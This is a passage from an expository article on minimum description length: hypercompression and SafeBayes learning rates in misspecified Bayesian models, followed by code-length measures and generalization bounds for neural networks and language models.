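With these coins the advantage soon disappears because the weights become unequal. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are $2^{20}$ to 1 in favour of the 0.8 coin, although it is no better than its rival. In the regression, the mixture kept its advantage for about 100 observations. A model with many predictors can fit the noisy outcomes closely, so its hypotheses settle on a small noise variance. At an easy observation the predictors are all zero, so their coefficients have no effect and the hypotheses agree on a forecast near zero. Elsewhere the hypotheses disagree, so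 their average is a wider curve than at the easy observations. This imitates the real noise, which no single hypothesis in the list can do.

These savings in bits come with a poor forecast of the outcome itself. Suppose a forecaster uses a variance of 1/400 at the easy observations and 1/40 at the others, where the centre of her curve is off by 0.16. Compared with the best hypothesis, she saves 1.66 bits at each easy observation and loses 0.72 at each of the others. Her net gain is 0.47 bits per observation, but her squared error is 50 per cent larger than that of the best hypothesis.

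No single hypothesis can combine a low log loss with a large squared error in this way. If its expected squared error is E and its noise variance is σ², its expected log loss in nats is

$$\frac{E}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

which is never below ½ ln(2πeE), whatever the variance. A low log loss therefore requires a small E. The formula does not apply to mixtures, so the guarantee for the mixture's log loss says little about its squared error.

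Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression. The no-hypercompression inequality implies that if the model and the prior suited the data, the mixture would be very unlikely to beat a hypothesis drawn from the prior by a wide margin. In their experiment, the mixture led the best hypothesis by more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. The inequality gives such a lead a probability below one in ten trillion, so the data show that something is wrong with the model or the prior.

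This is awkward for MDL as a method of model selection. NML gives almost the same code lengths as the Bayesian mixture, so a model may win because mixtures of its hypotheses compress well, even if each hypothesis is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that we can no longer interpret an NML code length as compression with the help of the model alone. They suggest developing codes that cannot, on average, compress better than the best hypothesis in the model. Rissanen had written that compression can exploit a regularity without describing it, while estimation has to describe it explicitly. Here the mixture exploits the difference between easy and noisy observations, but none of the hypotheses describes it.

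In regression, adding all the mixtures to the model would mean allowing any combination of bell curves as the noise, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. For classifiers, Grünwald and Langford point out that the enlarged model may lead to a distribution with a low log loss that still mislabels more cases than the best classifier on the original list.

### A learning rate below 1

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to let the data count for less. In Bayes' rule, each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to

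$$w(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)^{\eta},$$

where w is the prior and η is the learning rate. With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the forecaster never learns anything. For a two-part code, the same change divides the length of the hypothesis's name by η. A rate of 1/2 gives the doubled penalty in the theorem of Barron and colleagues. It also rescues the good classifier in the example above, whose mistakes then count for about 360 bits against the 616 bits of the lucky one's name.

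To see how small η has to be, suppose a coin has a heads probability of 0.6 and the candidates are again 0.2 and 0.8, of which 0.8 is better. Proofs that MDL converges rely on the ratio of a rival's probability to that of the best hypothesis having an expected value of at most 1. This always holds if the best hypothesis is the true one. Here the ratio is 1/4 for heads and 4 for tails, so its expected value is 0.6/4 + 0.4 · 4 = 1.75. Raising the ratio to the power 0.29 changes these values to about 2/3 and 3/2, which lowers the expected value to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Any η between 0 and 0.29 therefore satisfies the inequality. With only two candidates, more data would identify the better one anyway, but with infinitely many, there may always be a rival that fits the data better by chance.

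This requirement on η is called the central condition. According to *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016), a broad class of regression models meets it for some positive η under certain assumptions, all of which hold in Grünwald and van Ommen's example. One assumption is that extreme outcomes are very rare. If their probability falls off only as a power of their size, no positive η meets the condition.

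Nobody knows the source, so the forecaster has to learn the rate from the data. Choosing the rate with the smallest total log loss does not work, because the mixture's log loss is already very low and the chosen rate ends up close to 1. Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, is also prequential, but it adds up the weighted average of the hypotheses' own losses instead of the loss of the averaged forecast, and picks the rate with the smallest total. For the coins 0.2 and 0.8 at equal weights, the average loss is 1.32 bits per toss, while the loss of the averaged forecast is 1 bit. Mixing cannot lower the average loss, so that loss is low only when most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict well by themselves.

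In the regression experiment with easy observations, SafeBayes usually chose a rate of about 0.4 from the first 100 observations. Its squared error was far below that of the ordinary mixture. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as in the experiment without easy ones. That is the best one could hope for when half of the observations carry almost no information.

SafeBayes has several drawbacks. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than the ordinary mixture in the main experiments. It also has to process the data once for each candidate rate, and Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25. Its proof of convergence assumes that the ratio between any two hypotheses' probabilities is bounded, which is false for bell curves, so the evidence that it works for regression comes from simulations. The forecaster also has to decide which loss matters. For log loss, Grünwald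 and van Ommen recommend the ordinary mixture with η = 1, because the lower rate gives up the advantage of mixing.

### Are the examples realistic?

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data "evilly". Anyone who plotted the observations would notice that half of them lie exactly at zero, and would probably change the model. But Grünwald and van Ommen argue that a milder form of the same problem may be hard to see. When they let the observations at zero scatter slightly around it, all the effects persisted but were smaller. In 2014 they did not know whether such cases occur in practice.

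A Bayesian could also object that Bayes' rule was never meant for wrong models. Grünwald and Langford reply that people routinely use it for them, especially in classification, where the modeller often does not know how the mistakes arise. They concede that statisticians mostly apply the paper's method of turning classifiers into distributions to classifiers with graded outputs, while the theorem covers only those that output a bare label. For decision trees, the usual approach allows a different error rate in each branch, which avoids the problem but needs a much larger model.

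The choice of code is also open to criticism. Kearns and colleagues had found that MDL overfit, and Grünwald and Langford cite a 1999 paper in which Wallace and colleagues attributed this to a code that ignores how precisely a hypothesis has to be stated. With a slightly different code, MDL apparently did well on the same problem. A sensible code for realistic hypotheses might likewise avoid the inconsistency, but the researcher would have to find that code, and more data would not make up for a poor one.

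Grünwald and Roos report that Rianne de Heide found the problem in 2016 with MDL and Bayesian regression on some real data sets. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) includes simulated and real data on which a learning rate other than 1 substantially outperforms the ordinary rule. The failure is therefore more than a curiosity, but these examples don't establish how common it is.

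In the regressions of *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), by contrast, the method of choosing the rate hardly affected the squared error and mainly changed how uncertain the forecaster was about the coefficients. One would expect this in a single model with few coefficients and plenty of data, because the estimates stay close to the best fit at any moderate rate. The rate matters much more when it also determines which of 50 models gets the weight.

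*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the alternatives. A single learning rate cannot in general give the right uncertainty for every parameter at once. A small rate also keeps log loss, whose penalty for improbable outcomes has no upper limit, so removing one outlier can change the conclusions. Many statisticians now replace log loss in Bayes' rule with the loss they care about, such as the number of wrong labels, or with one that limits the influence of outliers. They then also need a learning rate to set the scale of the loss, which determines how quickly the data outweigh the prior. Code lengths are measured in bits, but the scale of any other loss is arbitrary.

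## 2018 to 2026: code lengths of neural networks as a guide to forecasting

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a forecast through layers of simple calculations. Training on examples sets the numbers used in these calculations, called weights. Many networks have more weights than training examples, and Rissanen's 1978 formula gives absurd results for them. For a network with a million weights that learns to sort 50,000 photographs into ten categories, the penalty of (k/2) log n is 7.8 million bits, while listing the 50,000 labels takes 166,000. By this count no such network should ever be selected, yet much larger ones label more than nine in ten new photographs correctly.

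The formula assumes that the data determine every parameter with about the same precision and that observations far outnumber parameters. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves all of a network's forecasts unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the individual weights.

Goodness of fit is no better a guide, because image networks can learn to reproduce randomly assigned labels perfectly. By the counting bound, no code is likely to shorten such labels by more than a few bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018) therefore asked in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* whether networks shorten the description of real labels when that description includes whatever the receiver needs to rebuild the network.

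### Sending the labels

A sender and a receiver both have a set of pictures, but only the sender has the labels. In a two-part code, the sender transmits a neural network's weights, then the labels encoded using the network's predictions. At 32 bits per weight, a million weights take 32 million bits. The sender can shorten this by deleting weights that hardly matter and rounding the rest. The sender can also train the network along only a few random directions, which the receiver can generate from a shared random seed. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, 290 directions are enough to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and transmitting the network's coordinates along them takes 9,280 bits at 32 bits each.

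The variational code, which goes back to work by Hinton and van Camp in 1993, states each weight only as precisely as necessary. The sender and the receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a distribution β instead of a single set of weights, and the length is

$$D(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[-\log p_\theta(\text{labels}\mid\text{pictures})\right].$$

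The first term, the relative entropy between β and α, is the number of bits needed to send the weights. Suppose the prior α for a weight is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If β for that weight is centred on 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight takes 2.4 bits, and if β equals α it takes none. The sender picks the exact weights at random from β and can use this random choice to send part of another message, so the bits that specify unimportant digits are not wasted.

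In the prequential code, the sender encodes a first block of labels without a network. Both sides train a network on that block, use it to encode or decode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue in this way. The receiver can repeat the training exactly, so the sender never sends the weights.

Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. The lengths below are in thousands of bits. For the three two-part codes, they include only the weights, so the full lengths are greater.

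| Code | MNIST: length | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: length | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels listed outright | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random directions | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
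| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(Elsewhere the authors give 24.1 for the variational code on MNIST, and slightly lower accuracies for both variational networks.)

The prequential code for CIFAR-10 takes 0.9 bits per label, compared with 3.3 for a plain list. Large networks thus do compress the labels, but not every code shows this. The variational code also favoured small networks that forecast poorly, so choosing a network with it would have given worse results than cross-validation. Blier and Ollivier could not explain its weakness, but they suspected that training had not found the best β, that independent bell curves were too crude for β, or that even the exact Bayesian mixture would learn too slowly. When they applied the variational code to random labels, it became as long as a plain list and the weights held no information.

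The catch-up phenomenon appeared here too. After 1,000 pictures, one network for CIFAR-10 encoded new labels in fewer bits than the plain list, but its total code remained longer than the list until 5,000. Switching between networks, as van Erven and colleagues had proposed, shortened the code.

### Why a rule with a short description seldom errs

A short prequential code is evidence of good forecasting almost by definition, because its length is the network's total log loss on labels it had not yet seen. For a two-part code, the connection between a short code and good forecasting has to be proved.

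Let a rule be any function that gives one answer for each input. Fix a prefix code for rules before seeing the data, and write |f| for the number of bits that name the rule f. Now draw m independent examples from some source. A rule that errs with probability ε gets all of them right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Choose a small risk δ of being misled, and give each rule its own threshold:

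$$\varepsilon_f = \frac{|f|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

If the error of f is above its threshold, f gets all m examples right with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon_f m} = \delta\,2^{-|f|}$. By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ over all rules. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has an error at or below its threshold. Because this holds for all rules at once, it also holds for a rule chosen after seeing the data.

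A rule of k bits that fits all m examples therefore has an error at most of order k/m. With 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and a 1 per cent risk that the bound fails, the error is at most 0.7 per cent. With 10,000 examples the limit is 7 per cent. For a network with a million weights at 32 bits each, the limit is above 100 per cent with fewer than 22 million examples, so a guarantee for networks depends on finding much shorter codes.

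The list of possible rules can be very long without making each rule's name much longer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that replacing a list of equally long names with one a million times longer adds only about 20 bits to each name.

### New data from a different source

The proof works because the examples and the new data come from the same source, so a rule that often errs on new data would probably have erred on the examples. A rule that is always right on the training source and always wrong on another is certain to fit the examples, whatever the length of its description.

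Preferring short rules can even cause the failure. Suppose the correct rule accepts a string if it consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training examples are all the strings of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts exactly these two strings fits every example, and it may have a shorter description than a rule that counts. If so, MDL selects the rule that accepts only these two strings, which wrongly rejects 000111.

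Chenxiao Yang and colleagues saw a similar failure in Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained Transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with answers from 0 to 9. One network read the whole record of the calculation so far, and another read only the subproblem at hand. On new calculations no longer than those in training, both were right at least 99.6 per cent of the time. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the network that read everything was right 14 per cent of the time, while the other was still right 99.6 per cent of the time. The full record allows shortcuts, such as copying an earlier result that happens to equal the final answer in the training examples. The experiment shows that a network can be almost always right on one source of data and little better than guessing on another. It does not prove that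 the shortcut was the shorter rule, because nobody can calculate the shortest description of what these networks learned.

### Does compression imply generalization?

Blier and Ollivier remarked that the prequential code must somehow contain the trained network, because the receiver can rebuild it from the decoded labels. They suggested measuring the network's share of the code length as the prequential length minus the final network's log loss on the same labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) set out to make this precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They call the difference the regret, although it is measured against the trained network rather than the best possible one.

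Keep the pictures fixed, let the labels Y vary as the source dictates, and suppose that the labels determine the final weights θ. Let T(θ) be the probability that training ends at θ, and T(Y|θ) the probability of the labels for someone who knows only the weights. Write P(Y) for the true probability of the labels and Q(Y) for their probability under the prequential code. If the trained network gives the labels at least the probability T(Y|θ), then

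$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \log\frac{T(Y\mid\theta)}{Q(Y)} \;=\; \log\frac{1}{T(\theta)} + \log\frac{P(Y)}{Q(Y)}.$$

The equality holds because T(Y|θ)T(θ) = P(Y). The expected value of the last term is never negative, because no code is shorter on average than the one for the true distribution. On average, the regret is therefore at least the number of bits needed to specify the weights in a code based on T.

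Lincen Yang and colleagues concede that nobody can check the condition on T(Y|θ) directly. It looks doubtful for weights stored to many digits, because changing one label will usually change some digit, so the weights identify the labels completely. But for a network that fits nearly every label, whether the condition holds matters little. Training computes the weights from the labels, so on average the weights never take more bits than the labels do, and for such a network the regret is almost all of the labels' code length.

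Their next step, a guarantee about errors on a test set, fails. The description in their proof must also identify the training examples, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. The guarantee can therefore exclude only outcomes with a probability below $2^{-39000}$. If a labelling is wrong on exactly 10,000 of the 60,000 pictures, the probability that a random split puts all 10,000 in the test set is about $2^{-39000}$, so the guarantee never excludes a test error of 100 per cent, however small the regret. Their version for training with random elements has the same flaw.

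The experiments used 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, the training settings and the selection of 15,000 training pictures. Among networks that fitted at least 85 per cent of their training labels, the correlation between the regret and the gap between test and training performance was 0.92, both for log loss and for the share of wrong labels. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 respectively, and the best competing measure reached 0.84 and 0.72. On 99 networks for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the correlation was again above 0.9. Three badly underfitted networks had a negative regret, which cannot be a code length.

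A high correlation between the regret and the gap in log loss is not very surprising, because both measure performance on unseen images, one during training and the other afterwards. The regret per example is the average log loss on blocks that the network had not yet seen, minus the final training loss. The gap is the loss on the test set minus the same training loss. The regret is useful when there is no test set to spare, but the correlation mainly shows that a network's performance on earlier forecasts predicts its performance on later ones.

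### Excess description length

A network that memorises its training data has a large regret whether or not it has learned anything useful. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, therefore subtract the loss on new data instead of the training loss:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss on example } i \text{ before training on it} \;-\; n\cdot\text{test loss of the final network}.$$

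Suppose the labels are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The network forecasts 1/2 for every toss it has not seen and memorises each toss afterwards. The prequential length is 1,000 bits and the final training loss is zero, so the regret is 1,000 bits. The loss on new tosses is still one bit each, so the excess description length is zero. (If memorising makes the network overconfident about new tosses, the two terms need not cancel.)

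In expectation, EDL adds up how much worse the network did on new data at each training step than at the end. It cannot be negative if no step makes the network worse on average. Training for too long can make the network worse on new data, and a negative value is then a sign of overfitting.

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for fine-tuning, in which a finished language model gets further training on a narrower task, to find out whether this training brings out an ability the model already had or teaches a new one. Consider two models whose forecasts are perfect after fine-tuning. The first could already apply either of two rules but had no information about which one the task requires. One yes-or-no example identifies the rule, so the excess description length is 1 bit. The second has to learn 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts. It must see each fact once, which takes about 520 random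 examples on average, and its excess description length is 100 bits.

Their preview of a companion study covers language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning only a small set of weights began to do worse than fine-tuning all of them at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when the model already had the ability, and above 1 bit per weight when the ability was new. Randomly shuffled labels gave a value near zero, as the theory predicts.

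The measure is of limited use for forecasting because calculating it requires the test loss. Donoway and colleagues state a generalization bound, but it only rearranges the definition and cannot predict the test loss. The measure also depends on the training method, so changing the learning rate can change its value for the same network and data.

### Shorter codes for language models

The prequential code is wasteful for text. Even a perfect forecaster cannot be sure of the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the code grows with every token, even when the network is learning little. In *Requential Coding* (July 2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the bits that this uncertainty adds.

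The method uses two networks. The teacher trains on real text, and the student trains only on samples drawn from the student itself. Because the sender and the receiver have the same student and the same random numbers, they can generate the same numbered list of samples. The sender uses the teacher to choose a sample so that, on average, the chosen samples look like the teacher's own, and transmits only that sample's number. Both sides then train the student on the sample and repeat. The number takes about as many bits as the relative entropy between teacher and student, plus a small overhead for each batch. If the data were coin tosses, and the student gave heads a probability of 1/2 and the teacher 0.6, the relative entropy would be about 0.03 bits per toss, compared with one bit per toss for the prequential code.

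For networks with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, the new code took less than 400 million bits, or 4 per weight. The prequential code took more than the 3.2 billion bits needed to store every weight at 32 bits. Larger networks also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach a given loss, even with a hundred times as many weights.

Qiu and colleagues used these lengths in a version of the k-bit guarantee that allows for an imperfect fit. At 20 training tokens per weight, a common ratio for language models, the code took roughly one bit per weight. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the guarantee then limits the loss on new text to the training loss plus a margin of at least 0.6 nats per token, compared with at least 2.0 at 4 bits per weight. Even 0.6 nats is a wide margin for a network that has seen each token only once, because its losses on old and new text are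 normally almost the same.

The guarantee may be more useful for deciding when to stop training. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was tightest after about one pass. Further passes lowered the training loss but lengthened the code enough to outweigh the benefit. Qiu and colleagues have not yet used it to design better training methods. The guarantee applies to the student, not to a network trained in the ordinary way, and calculating it takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The code never gets shorter when the student forgets something. Like the simpler version, the guarantee covers only new data from the training source.

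*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses code lengths to choose training data. Epiplexity is the length of the program in the shortest two-part description of the data, when the program must run within a time limit. Data that no fast program can tell from random have almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity tracks performance on other tasks, but they warn that it does not guarantee good results on any particular task, because the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

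One can also train a network to minimise a code length directly. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) proved that there are codes for Transformers whose shortest descriptions, as the networks grow, come within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve. For training, they used a variational code whose prior is a mixture of bell curves that adapts to the weights. On an algorithmic task, weights set by hand had a short code and forecast new cases well. Standard training methods, started from random weights, did not find such a solution even with the same code length as the objective.
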